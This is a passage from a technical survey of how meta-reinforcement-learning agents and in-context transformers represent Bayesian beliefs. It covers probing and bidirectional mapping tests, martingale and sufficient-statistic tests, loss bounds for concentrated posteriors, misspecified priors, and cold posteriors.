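It is zero if the memory reveals nothing about the belief. They estimated a lower bound on it by training a network to distinguish memories paired with their own beliefs from memories paired with the beliefs of other histories. Their agents learned the value of each action with a recurrent network. The problems were general partially observed ones rather than meta-reinforcement learning specifically, though some have a hidden feature that stays fixed throughout an episode, much like a task.

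One of these is a T-shaped maze in which the first observation reveals whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this along a 50-step corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network four times each. Mutual information and return rose together during training, with a linear correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the highest return. The best had about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits.

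However, only one of those 6.67 bits concerns the treasure. The rest concern the agent's position in the corridor, so a network that encoded the position perfectly but retained no information about the treasure could still score 5.67 bits. The maze also doesn't test uncertainty, because the exact belief always puts all its probability on one state. A better test is a hiking problem in which the agent observes only a noisy altitude, not the direction it is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the exact belief there with a large set of weighted guesses. Return rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, with a correlation of 0.60. Both quantities increase with training, though, so the correlation doesn't show that a better belief caused the higher return.

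In the same study, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory's information about these variables fell while its information about the useful ones rose, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Even so, with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze itself, because there is much more to record about random drift.

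Others have found decodable beliefs in quite different networks. *Emergence of Belief-Like Representations through Reinforcement Learning* (Hennig, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports them in a recurrent network that learned only to estimate future reward. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), earlier work established that recurrent networks and transformers trained to predict the next symbol represent Bayesian beliefs that a linear probe can read.

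A probe can succeed even on an untrained recurrent network, so its success alone doesn't show that a network has learned to compute the posterior. An untrained network's random weights tend to map each history to a different memory state, and a flexible enough probe can learn to compute posteriors from those states. The probe is then doing the inference on data that the network has only stored. Mikulik and colleagues suspected this effect when they found that the memory states of their untrained bandit agents mapped well onto the exact statistics.

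*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes decoding stricter by using linear probes, which can compute less on their own, and comparing them with probes trained on shuffled or randomly drawn beliefs. These controls detect a probe that can fit any target, but not a network that only stores its input, since a stored history predicts its own posterior better than a shuffled one. The study therefore also checks whether the activations carry beliefs specific to the process that generated the sequence, and whether they reflect more than the last few symbols. Even with these checks, decoding shows only that the information is available, and the policy may not use it.

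### Comparing behaviour with a Bayes-optimal agent

Mikulik and colleagues chose ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. They trained a recurrent network ten times on each, with 20 steps per episode, and compared it with the optimal agent over 500 episodes.

The prediction problems are more revealing than the bandits because the network outputs a probability distribution. Mikulik and colleagues fed the trained and Bayes-optimal agents the same observations and summed the KL divergences between their predictions. For the bandits, they compared only total rewards, because several different policies can be optimal. The trained agents were nearly indistinguishable from the optimal ones on both measures. In two illustrated cases, the match also held for 30 steps, compared with 20 in training. The training runs differed early on,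 but all converged on Bayes-optimal behaviour.

Alver and Precup compared a meta-RL agent with an agent that knew the task from the second episode on. Over 20 training runs, both the learning curves and the final returns matched, but only in environments where one episode is enough to identify the task.

Reward is an imprecise measure of how accurate an agent's beliefs are. In the earlier example, the squared posterior puts 0.94 on A after one beacon reading instead of 0.7, but an agent that acts on it goes to the same goal as the exact agent and succeeds just as often. The error affects its behaviour only when it must decide whether to accept a penalty for more evidence. Up to two more readings would raise the true chance of success by 0.13, but this agent expects to gain at most 0.06, so at some penalties it stops too early. A behavioural test therefore reveals a badly calibrated belief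 only if the problem includes choices that depend on how sure the agent is.

### Mapping the memory both ways

Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter test that combines decoding with behaviour and treats each agent as a machine that moves from one internal state to another. They trained a network to translate the trained agent's memory into the state of the Bayes-optimal agent. They then checked whether the translated states stayed close to the true ones throughout an episode, and whether the optimal agent, started from a translated state, produced the right output. They repeated the test in the opposite direction, from the optimal agent to the trained one.

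If the memory translates well into the exact state, it contains everything in that state, and if the reverse translation also works well, it contains nothing more. For a coin with an unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same exact posterior. If an agent stores the two sequences differently, its memory can still translate into the posterior, but the reverse translation fails because no function can map one posterior to two memories.

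Translating memories into exact states worked well, and the translated states produced nearly the right outputs. The reverse translation sometimes produced noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think the memories kept distinctions that the exact posterior drops, which fits the earlier point that reward-based training doesn't require memories to be minimal. They limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it.

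### Near-optimal agents without compact beliefs

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, asked whether prediction would remove the surplus. They compared RL-squared with a predictive agent similar to VariBAD. Unlike VariBAD, the predictive agent has decoders that predict only the next observation and reward, and what it has to infer may change during an episode. Apart from the decoders, the two agents have the same layers, including a narrow bottleneck layer between memory and policy. In the predictive agent, this bottleneck holds the means and variances of the belief.

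The problems included two-armed bandits and several versions of Tiger, a standard problem in which one door hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7 or 0.8. In the moving version, the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step, so old evidence becomes less reliable. The problems also included an eleven-armed bandit like the one Wang and colleagues used, in which the reward from one poor arm identifies the good arm, and a task in which a cart must find a hidden goal from noisy rewards.

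Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return on most of these problems, but their bottlenecks differed. The table gives the mean squared error of the translated states, in hundredths.

| Problem | Memory to exact belief: RL-squared | Memory to exact belief: predictive agent | Exact belief to memory: RL-squared | Exact belief to memory: predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
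| Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Eleven-armed bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the two Tiger rows, the exact belief was at least as easy to recover from RL-squared as from the predictive agent, so a test of decoding alone would have rated RL-squared slightly better. RL-squared did worse in the other direction, when its internal state had to be recovered from the exact belief. Its state contained enough information about the tiger, but also details that an exact belief leaves out.

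The eleven-armed bandit is different. RL-squared learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the answer consistently, and its bottleneck was a poor match in both directions. Only the predictive agent found the Bayes-optimal policy. The same was true of the moving tiger with accuracy 0.7. (Wang and colleagues' agent did solve its eleven-armed bandit, but Kuo and colleagues consider their version harder, because only the size of the payout identifies the good arm.)

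The improvement didn't extend to the predictive agent's recurrent layer. In the two-armed bandit, translating from the exact belief to that layer's state gave an error of 21, compared with 11 for RL-squared. Prediction therefore produced a compact belief in the layer built to hold one, but the recurrent layer feeding it still held much more information.

Two ablations help to explain the compact belief. Without the KL term, learned beliefs matched the exact ones less closely in most problems, and in the eleven-armed bandit the error in mapping memory to exact belief rose from 0.08 to about 24. Training the encoder with the policy's gradient as well brought no overall improvement. The size of the bottleneck mattered little in that bandit once it had more than two units. The decoders made training 30 to 40 per cent slower. Predicting only the next step was enough in these problems, unlike on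 VariBAD's grid.

Kuo and colleagues then tested whether the better beliefs helped on new problems. They trained both agents on the moving tiger with accuracy 0.7 and tested them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to the optimum, and RL-squared's was −25.6. Some or all of this gap may have carried over from training, because RL-squared had already failed to reach the optimum at 0.7.

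The result also doesn't show that the predictive agent's belief was right in the new problem. If the tiger stays put and the agent hears it twice on the left, the exact probability that it is on the left is 0.84 with accuracy 0.7 and 0.94 with accuracy 0.8. An agent that had perfectly learned the update rule for 0.7 would be too cautious at 0.8 and might listen once more than necessary. An extra listen lowers the return by 1, whereas opening the wrong door lowers it by 100, so an agent whose belief is somewhat too broad can still earn a nearly optimal return.

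A second experiment trained the agents on eleven-armed bandits where the good arm was one of the first five, then continued training on bandits where it was one of the other five. The predictive agent learned the new set significantly faster. Because its weights were still changing, this is evidence about transfer between training runs, not about adaptation through a belief. As before, RL-squared was first trained on a problem it handles poorly.

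### Signs of overconfidence in a recurrent memory

Translating a memory into an exact posterior requires knowing that posterior. To measure a trained recurrent agent's uncertainty without that knowledge, de Vries and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The more sharply the log-probability curves at the peak, the smaller the Gaussian's variance.

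Suppose a coin with an unknown bias $p$, all biases being equally likely at first, has come up heads eight times and tails twice. The log-probability of $p$ is $8 \ln p + 2 \ln(1-p)$ plus a constant, and it peaks at $p = 0.8$. The curvature there is

$$\frac{8}{0.8^2} + \frac{2}{0.2^2} = 62.5,$$

so the approximate variance is $1/62.5 = 0.016$. The exact variance is 0.014.

For a recurrent agent, there is no formula for the posterior whose curvature one could take. de Vries and colleagues therefore assume that the memory $m_t$ is the peak of a distribution over a latent task variable, and that each past transition $x_i$ contributes a Gaussian factor. The precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, then becomes

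$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} J_i J_i^{\top}, \qquad J_i = \nabla_{m} f_\theta(x_i; m)\big|_{m = m_t}.$$

Each $J_i$ measures how much the network's response to transition $x_i$ would change if its memory were slightly different. If many responses depend strongly on the memory's exact value, the Gaussian is narrow. The method requires no new weights or retraining, so it can be applied to an already trained agent.

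The experiments compared several versions of the method with the plain recurrent network and with a variational one, which outputs a mean and a variance as VariBAD does. One version recomputes the matrices at the current memory for the last ten transitions, and another adds each step's matrix to a running total. The agents faced a five-armed bandit for 50 pulls and a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal for 100 steps. The bandit's payoff probabilities add up to 1 and tend to be concentrated on one or two arms. Each experiment used 30 random seeds and 128 test tasks.

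de Vries and colleagues did not compare the beliefs with exact posteriors. They looked for two features that an exact posterior should show as evidence accumulates. Its entropy should fall gradually, and the KL divergence between successive posteriors should approach zero, because later observations have less left to add. Agents trained with an explicit distribution from the start showed both. With the running total applied to a finished plain agent, the entropy fell steadily but the divergence between successive beliefs kept growing. The agent seemed to become ever more certain while continually changing its mind. de Vries and colleagues conclude that the plain network's memory is overconfident and never settles.

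The finding depends heavily on that one version. A trained agent's statistics stayed roughly flat and were largely uninformative with the ten-transition window or with a variational output fitted after training. As written, the formula's running total can only gain precision, so the entropy would fall whatever the agent observed. PEARL's product of Gaussians has the same problem.

This may also partly explain the growing divergence. When the variance $v$ hardly changes from one step to the next, moving the mean by $\delta$ gives a divergence of about $\delta^2 / 2v$. If the mean moves by 0.1 at every step, the divergence is 0.05 nats when $v$ is 0.1 and 5 nats when $v$ has fallen to 0.001. The result does show that the memory keeps moving, but a recurrent memory can move for reasons unrelated to its belief about the task, such as registering the latest input or counting steps.

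de Vries and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They call the assumption that the memory sits at the peak quite strict, note that nobody knows in advance what such a memory represents, and say that some mismatch between their model and the agents remains. They leave the resulting biases to future work. A separate experiment does give some support for an overly sharp memory. In a curve-fitting problem, they drew samples from the recomputed Gaussian around a finished network's memory and fed them to its output layers. Predictions became much worse, possibly because those layers had only ever received a single sharp point and couldn't handle values around it.

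De Vries and colleagues also describe the memory as inconsistent, a term they connect to *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021). There, an algorithm is consistent if it can, under certain assumptions, adapt to any task at test time. That definition concerns new tasks, while de Vries and colleagues observed a memory that doesn't converge on familiar ones. One problem may lead to the other, but their experiments don't test this.

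The plain recurrent agent nevertheless had the best returns. In the bandit, the regret of the agents with explicit distributions did not level off during testing in about half of the runs. The design put these agents at a disadvantage because their policy received only samples from the belief, not the belief itself. On the grid, regret levelled off for every method. A policy can learn to act well on familiar tasks even when its memory is overconfident. The recurrent agent's policy trained on the memory as it was, and its inputs did not include the width that de Vries and colleagues attached afterwards.

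### Properties that every Bayesian agent must have

The third kind of test requires neither an exact posterior nor reading the model's memory. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to decision-pretrained transformers. Such a model receives a record of actions and rewards from a bandit and learns to predict its best arm. Like Humplik and colleagues' belief network, it learns from correct answers supplied in the training data, whereas RL-squared learns from reward alone. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output would be the posterior probability that each arm is best, and drawing an arm from that output would be Thompson sampling.

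Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler broadly, as any agent whose action probabilities after a history $D$ have the form

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid w)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

where $K(a \mid w)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ if the task were known to be $w$. The prior can be anything. Two properties follow from this definition.

The first is that only the sufficient statistics of the history can affect the agent's choice. In a bandit whose arms pay 1 or 0, these are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the model a history and an altered copy with the same statistics. They made some copies by sorting the pulls from lowest to highest reward, and others by replacing an arm's rewards with its average plus noise that cancels out. They repeated this for 5,000 bandits at each setting and tested whether the average change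 in the probability of choosing each arm was zero.

Second, the agent's belief must be a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. A Bayesian agent can expect new evidence to change its belief, but it can't expect the belief to rise or fall on average, because it would already have made that adjustment. For example, after one reading of "A", the exact probability of A is 0.7. The next reading raises it to 0.94 with probability 0.52 or lowers it to 0.44 with probability 0.48, so its expected value is still 0.7.

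The agent that squares its posterior breaks this rule. Its confidence starts at 0.94. Under its own beliefs, the next reading will be "A" with probability 0.67, which would raise its confidence to 0.999. Otherwise, its confidence will drop to 0.49. Its expected confidence after the next reading is therefore 0.83, which is below 0.94. A martingale test can thus detect this kind of overconfidence without knowing the right answer.

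Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced such a test for language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. To apply the test to bandits, Chen and colleagues needed models that could simulate future rewards as well as actions, so they built two. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm together with a reward from it. GDPT learns from the records of an expert, such as a Thompson sampler, to predict the next action and reward. Each model generated 5,000 continuations from a fixed starting history, and Chen and colleagues compared the average of its later action probabilities with the original ones.

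The original model and both variants failed every sufficient-statistic test, whether the bandits' rewards were Gaussian, 1 or 0, or linearly dependent on known features of the arms. DPT′ also failed every martingale test. GDPT passed only two martingale tests, both from the 15 that used rewards of 1 or 0 and starting histories the model had collected itself. Yet with Gaussian rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Its action probabilities still differed from the Thompson sampler's on histories it had not collected itself. Regret close to that of Thompson sampling is therefore not enough to show that a model samples from a posterior.

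The martingale failures of DPT′ are weaker evidence than those of GDPT, because even an ideal version of DPT′ could fail. Suppose arm 1 is known to pay half the time, and arm 2 pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. The model has learned what the best arm pays, so when it simulates pulling arm 2, it generates a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, as if arm 2 were the best. Given what is known, the correct probability is 0.5. The inflated rewards raise the model's belief that arm 2 is best from 0.5 to 0.66 on average after one simulated step. GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it learns what actually followed in the records.

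The transformer's sensitivity to the order of the pulls is not the main cause of these failures. Chen and colleagues built versions of the original model and DPT′ that ignore this order. These versions pass the sorting test by construction, but they still failed whenever the rewards were replaced, and the DPT′ version still failed the martingale tests.

It is harder to tell how far these models are from Bayesian. With 5,000 samples, a test can detect very small deviations, so a p-value below $10^{-300}$ shows that a deviation exists but not that it is large. The altered histories are also unusual. Rewards in a real record seldom run from lowest to highest, so the model has had little training on such sequences, and its beliefs may be more accurate on ordinary ones. Passing both tests would also prove little, because an agent that ignores all evidence and always picks every arm with equal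 probability would pass, as would one that updates perfectly from a badly wrong prior.

The results also do not carry over directly to RL-squared, because an agent's actions can violate the martingale property even when its belief satisfies it. A Bayes-optimal bandit agent normally pulls its preferred arm with probability 1, and if there is any chance that it will later switch, the expected future probability of pulling that arm is below 1. To apply the test to RL-squared, researchers would first have to decode a belief from its memory, and a failed test could then be due to errors in the decoding.

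## Why a more concentrated belief can help on a new task

The basic algebraic argument that a more concentrated belief is more useful applies even to a task the agent hasn't trained on, as long as the prior gives that task some probability. But the argument assumes that the agent's belief equals the true posterior, and trained agents can be overconfident. If the belief is wrong, concentrating it can make the agent perform much worse.

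### What near-certainty is worth

Suppose the posterior gives one task, $w^*$, a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and the return over the rest of the trial always lies between 0 and $V$. The agent follows the policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for $w^*$. If $w^*$ is the true task, the agent loses nothing compared with one that knows the task. If another task is the true one, which has probability $\varepsilon$, it loses at most $V$. The average loss is therefore

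$$\sum_w p(w \mid \tau)\,\big[V_w^* - V_w(\pi^*)\big] \le \varepsilon V,$$

where $V_w(\pi^*)$ is the policy's expected return in task $w$ and $V_w^*$ is the highest expected return possible there. With $V = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the loss is at most 0.6. A Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well on average as $\pi^*$, so the same bound applies to it. Once the posterior is nearly certain, an agent that simply ignores its remaining doubt is close to Bayes-optimal, and the difficult planning problem of the Bayes-adaptive MDP has almost disappeared.

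When tasks form a continuum, such as goal positions on a plane, no single task gets a probability near 1, so the bound needs a small change. If the posterior assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to a group of similar tasks, and one policy loses at most $\delta$ in each of them, the average loss is at most $\delta + \varepsilon V$. This version usually applies to a held-out task. The agent only has to identify a neighbourhood of tasks in which the same behaviour works, rather than the exact task.

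The bound counts losses only from the present step on, so it excludes any losses the agent incurred while gathering evidence. A concentrated posterior is enough to make the loss small, but it isn't necessary. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent whose posterior is spread evenly over tasks 1, 2 and 3 loses nothing, because the left lever is best in all three.

### How fast evidence concentrates the posterior

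The log odds of two tasks are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each observation $o$ adds one term to them:

$$\log \frac{P(o \mid s, a, w^*)}{P(o \mid s, a, w)}.$$

If $w^*$ is the true task, the average of this term is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a,w^*) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s,a,w)\big)$ between the two tasks' predictions. The log odds of $w^*$ over $w$ therefore grow by that divergence, on average, at every step, and the probability of $w$ relative to $w^*$ shrinks exponentially. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) describes the same rate for much more general models.

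When the goal is at A, the beacon gives "A" with probability 0.7, which multiplies the odds of A over B by 7. It gives "B" with probability 0.1, which divides the odds by 7, and the other two letters leave them unchanged. The log odds rise by an average of $0.6 \ln 7$, or about 1.17 nats, per reading, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about six readings. A beacon that is right 40 per cent of the time, and gives each wrong letter 20 per cent of the time, adds only 0.14 nats per reading and needs about 50 readings.

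The divergence depends on the action, so the agent's behaviour determines how fast its belief concentrates. If each reading and each move takes one step, an agent that wants odds of 1,000 to 1 should walk to the better beacon if it is no more than about 40 steps away. Repeating an action that has the same outcome probabilities under both tasks doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

An agent takes longer to tell similar tasks apart. If it measures a position with Gaussian noise, the divergence between two candidate positions grows with the square of the distance between them, so positions 1 centimetre apart take 100 times as many measurements to distinguish as positions 10 centimetres apart. The delay is often harmless, because similar tasks usually require similar actions. It does harm when a small difference completely changes the best action, for instance when it determines whether a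 bridge will hold.

### A hypothesis about the policy

The loss bound assumes that the agent already has a good policy for $w^*$. A concentrated belief might also make such a policy easier to learn. A meta-trained policy has to choose an action for every combination of state and belief. With four possible goals, uncertain beliefs vary along three dimensions, but there are only four kinds of near-certain belief, one for each goal. When the belief is near-certain, the policy faces the same problem as one that receives the task as an input. If most training trials end with a near-certain belief, the policy is trained extensively on this simpler problem, and on a held-out task it would only have to generalise from the training tasks to a similar one.

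The evidence for the hypothesis that a more concentrated belief can help on a new task is indirect. In the locomotion experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues trained a policy that received the true task description, and VariBAD performed almost as well as that policy during the first episode. But those tasks are easy to identify, and some had appeared in training.

A more concentrated belief could also plausibly hurt. A near-certain belief works much like a label, and a policy trained on a few dozen tasks could memorise a separate behaviour for each label. A held-out task would then produce a label between those seen in training. A policy that acts under a broader belief has to find behaviour that suits several tasks at once, which may transfer better. For tasks outside the training distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect that the inference will be wrong and that the policy won't be able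 to interpret the changed belief. One useful experiment would give a policy the true description of each held-out task from the start. If the policy still did badly, a more concentrated belief could not fix the problem.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) argue informally that a more concentrated posterior improves control in decision-pretrained transformers, the kind of model that Chen and colleagues tested. They build on earlier theory in which such a model implicitly does posterior sampling. As the model's record of the current task grows, its posterior concentrates on the true task, the sampled task resembles the true one more closely, and performance rises. The loss bound can be adapted to this case. If the posterior puts probability $1-\varepsilon$ on one task, the sampled task and the true one differ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, so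 the average loss is at most $2\varepsilon V$.

The account assumes that test tasks come from the training distribution and that the model is a posterior sampler. The results of Chen and colleagues contradict the second assumption. The main experiments by Dong and colleagues don't test the argument directly because they vary the quality of the record, not its length.

### A theorem about prediction

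*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026; first posted October 2025) proves a related result about in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In the paper's setting, each task belongs to one of $M$ types, such as linear functions or a particular family of curves. The model must predict an unknown function's value at a new point from $k$ noisy examples of the function.

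They split the squared error into two parts. One is the gap between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which depends on the model and its training. The other is the error of the ideal predictor itself, which only more examples can reduce. The theorem bounds this second part by

$$\text{error when the type is known} + 5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-Dk/2} + (M-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right).$$

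The first term is the worst-case error, which is the error of the best possible predictor on the hardest function of the true type. The functions' values lie between $-B$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the true type. $D$ is a lower bound on the average amount each example adds to the log odds of the true type over any wrong one. $C$ also depends on how much those log odds fluctuate.

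The expression in brackets is an upper limit on the average probability that the posterior still gives to wrong types. The factor of 5 arises because a wrong type can add up to $B^2$ through its own uncertainty and up to $4B^2$ through the distance between its prediction and the true type's. As probability moves to the right type, this extra error disappears, and the predictor does about as well as one that knew the type from the start.

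The guarantee can be quite loose. Suppose there are two equally likely types with one function each, and each example adds 1 nat on average under Gaussian noise. The expression in brackets takes 74 examples to fall below 0.01, but by direct calculation, the wrong type's average probability is that low after 16. Identification was also fast in the experiments. A transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions closely followed the exact Bayesian predictor, and after a few examples its error approached that of a predictor told the type. With three types, more noise slowed identification.

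The result doesn't extend to control without further work. The examples arrive independently of the model's predictions, so the model doesn't have to seek out informative ones. The theorem assumes that each example favours the true type on average, whatever came before, and an agent that stays on an empty cell violates that assumption. Squared error is also a milder penalty than many tasks impose. It stays small when a prediction is slightly wrong, but a slightly wrong belief can send an agent to the wrong goal. Finally, the bound requires the true type to be in the mixture, because the first term in the brackets grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

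### The same sharpening can hurt or help

The loss bound doesn't apply to a belief sharpened without evidence, because $\varepsilon$ has to be the true probability of error. For example, suppose the beacon agent makes a single decision, where going to the right goal earns 1, going to a wrong one earns −3, and waiting earns 0. If A is the goal with probability $p$, going there earns $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, so the agent should go only if $p$ is above 0.75.

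After one reading of "A", the correct probability of A is 0.70 and the agent should wait. If it squares and rescales its probabilities, as before, its belief in A rises to 0.94. It then expects to earn 0.77, so it goes, but it loses 0.20 on average.

Suppose the agent has had two readings of "A", so the correct probability of A is 0.94, but its learned belief is too wide and gives A only 0.70. The agent waits and earns nothing. Squaring the same four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the correct values, and the agent then goes and earns 0.77 on average.

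| Readings of "A" | Correct probability of A | Agent's belief in A | Decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.70 | 0.70 | wait | 0 |
| one | 0.70 | 0.94, after squaring | go | −0.20 |
| two | 0.94 | 0.70 | wait | 0 |
| two | 0.94 | 0.94, after squaring | go | 0.77 |

The agent has the same belief and acts the same way in the second and fourth rows. The belief alone doesn't show which row the agent is in, so a designer would have to measure the agent's calibration over many trials to find out.

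Squaring is a special case of raising every probability to the power $1/\mathcal{T}$ and rescaling, with the "temperature" $\mathcal{T}$ set to 0.5. A temperature below 1 sharpens the belief, and one above 1 widens it. The tasks stay in the same order of probability, but all log odds are multiplied by $1/\mathcal{T}$. Squaring therefore doubles them, as if the agent had counted all its evidence twice. If the belief is already exact and the policy makes the best use of it, no temperature can raise the expected return.

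An agent that acts by posterior sampling doesn't make the best use of its belief, so sharpening the belief can help even when it is exact. Suppose the agent has one attempt, with a reward of 1 for the right goal and 0 otherwise. After one reading of "A", its belief gives A a probability of 0.7 and each of the three other goals 0.1. Sampling from this belief succeeds 52 per cent of the time. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising them before sampling raises this to about 67 per cent, and always going to A would succeed 70 per cent of the time. Sampling sometimes sends the agent to a less likely goal, which is a form of exploration and doesn't help on the last attempt. An improvement after sharpening therefore doesn't prove that the belief was too wide.

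### When the prior is slightly wrong

A learned prior never exactly matches the true task distribution. In the long run this hardly matters, provided the prior gives the true task some probability, but an agent that must adapt within a few episodes doesn't have that much time. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new reader leaves.

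They bound the loss for Thompson sampling in a bandit with $H$ pulls. If the mean payoffs of any two arms differ by at most $B$, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B.$$

TV is the total-variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Roughly, the wrong prior can change the agent's choice at each of $H$ steps, and each changed choice can affect up to $H$ rewards because it leads to different data. With a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.5 over 5 pulls. Over 50 pulls, the bound is 50, which is uninformative because no agent could earn more than that. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the dependence on the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case, and they extend the bound to partially observed decision problems,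 which include Bayes-adaptive MDPs.

The proof requires that small changes in the posterior cause only small changes in the action probabilities, and the bound grows with this sensitivity, which sharpening increases. When two tasks are about equally likely, squaring the posterior doubles the effect of a small change in their probabilities, and an agent that always acts on the most probable task can switch entirely from one task to the other. Sharpening a belief therefore also makes the agent more vulnerable to errors in its prior.

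Some methods deliberately make the belief less concentrated. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) learns a prior over action values from earlier tasks, then widens it to allow for errors in estimating it from limited data. Its posterior sampler therefore starts out less certain than it would with the original estimate.

The sensitivity bound is useless for out-of-range tasks. If every test task lies outside the prior's support, the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound always exceeds the largest possible loss.

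### When the true task is not on the list

Suppose the goal is at a fifth place, E, which the agent's prior doesn't include. E is close to A, so the beacon's reading is "A" 40 per cent of the time and each of the other three letters 20 per cent of the time. After 20 readings, a typical split is 8, 4, 4 and 4.

The agent still assumes that the goal is one of the four and that the beacon is right 70 per cent of the time. Each reading of "A" multiplies the odds of A over B by 7, and each reading of "B" divides them by 7. After 8 readings of "A" and 4 of "B", the odds of A over B are $7^4$, or 2,401 to 1, and the odds of A over C and over D are higher still. The agent's belief in A is above 0.999. It goes to A, expecting to earn almost 1, and gets −3. After a single reading it would have waited, so the additional evidence made the result worse.

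The calculation follows Bayes' rule throughout. With each reading, the average log odds of A against any other location now grow by the difference between two divergences, each measured from the true distribution of readings. That distribution is 0.19 nats from what the agent expects if the goal is at A and 0.58 nats from what it expects for each of the other locations. The average log odds therefore shift towards A by 0.39 nats per reading, even though A's predictions are also wrong.

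Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version for independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the prior leaves out the truth, the posterior concentrates near the model the prior allows that has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Their proof requires that the prior give enough probability to models near this one and that the set of models not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that prior support near the nearest model is not enough by itself. For a short list of models like the beacon's, an ordinary law of large numbers is enough, provided a single model is nearest.

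"Nearest" refers to predicted observations, so the best action for the nearest task may or may not be right for the real one. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian regression can recover the right curve even when it assumes the wrong shape for the noise. Similarly, suppose the goal is at A but the beacon is less accurate than the agent thinks, right only 40 per cent of the time. The same 20 readings then lead to the same belief of 0.999, and this time the agent goes to the right place. It is still overconfident, because with the correct accuracy the probability of A would be 0.84. The agent can't tell from the readings alone whether it has a poor beacon or a missing goal.

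If no task is nearest, chance can make the agent certain of one goal. Suppose the beacon is broken and gives each letter 25 per cent of the time. After 100 readings, the counts of two given letters typically differ by about 7, which is enough for the agent to favour one letter's goal over the other's by more than 800,000 to 1. It may later become just as certain of a different goal.

If the goal were at A and the beacon worked as assumed, 8 or fewer readings of "A" out of 20 would occur only about 0.5 per cent of the time. This poor fit is a warning sign, but the posterior doesn't show it, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data and leaves only the comparison between the listed tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest keeping VariBAD's decoder running on new tasks and treating large prediction errors as a sign that a task lies outside the training distribution.

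Reinforcement learning also differs from the theorem's setting because the agent's belief affects what it observes next. A confident agent stops consulting the beacon and goes to A. If the trial continued after that, the reward of −3 would rule out A and leave B, C and D with probability 1/3 each, and an exact Bayesian agent would go back to waiting. Acting on a wrong belief can therefore reveal that it is wrong, though the agent still receives the low reward. An agent may respond more slowly if its training discouraged reversals, as VariBAD's KL penalty does.

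### Cold posteriors in deep Q-learning

Bayesian neural networks often perform better when researchers sharpen their posterior without new evidence. These networks have a distribution over their weights $\theta$ instead of one fixed setting, and the sharpened version, after seeing data $\mathcal{D}$, is

$$p_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big]^{1/\mathcal{T}}, \qquad \mathcal{T} < 1.$$

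An improvement at $\mathcal{T} < 1$ is called the cold posterior effect. It is surprising because $\mathcal{T} = 1$ should give the best predictions if the prior and likelihood are correct and inference is exact.

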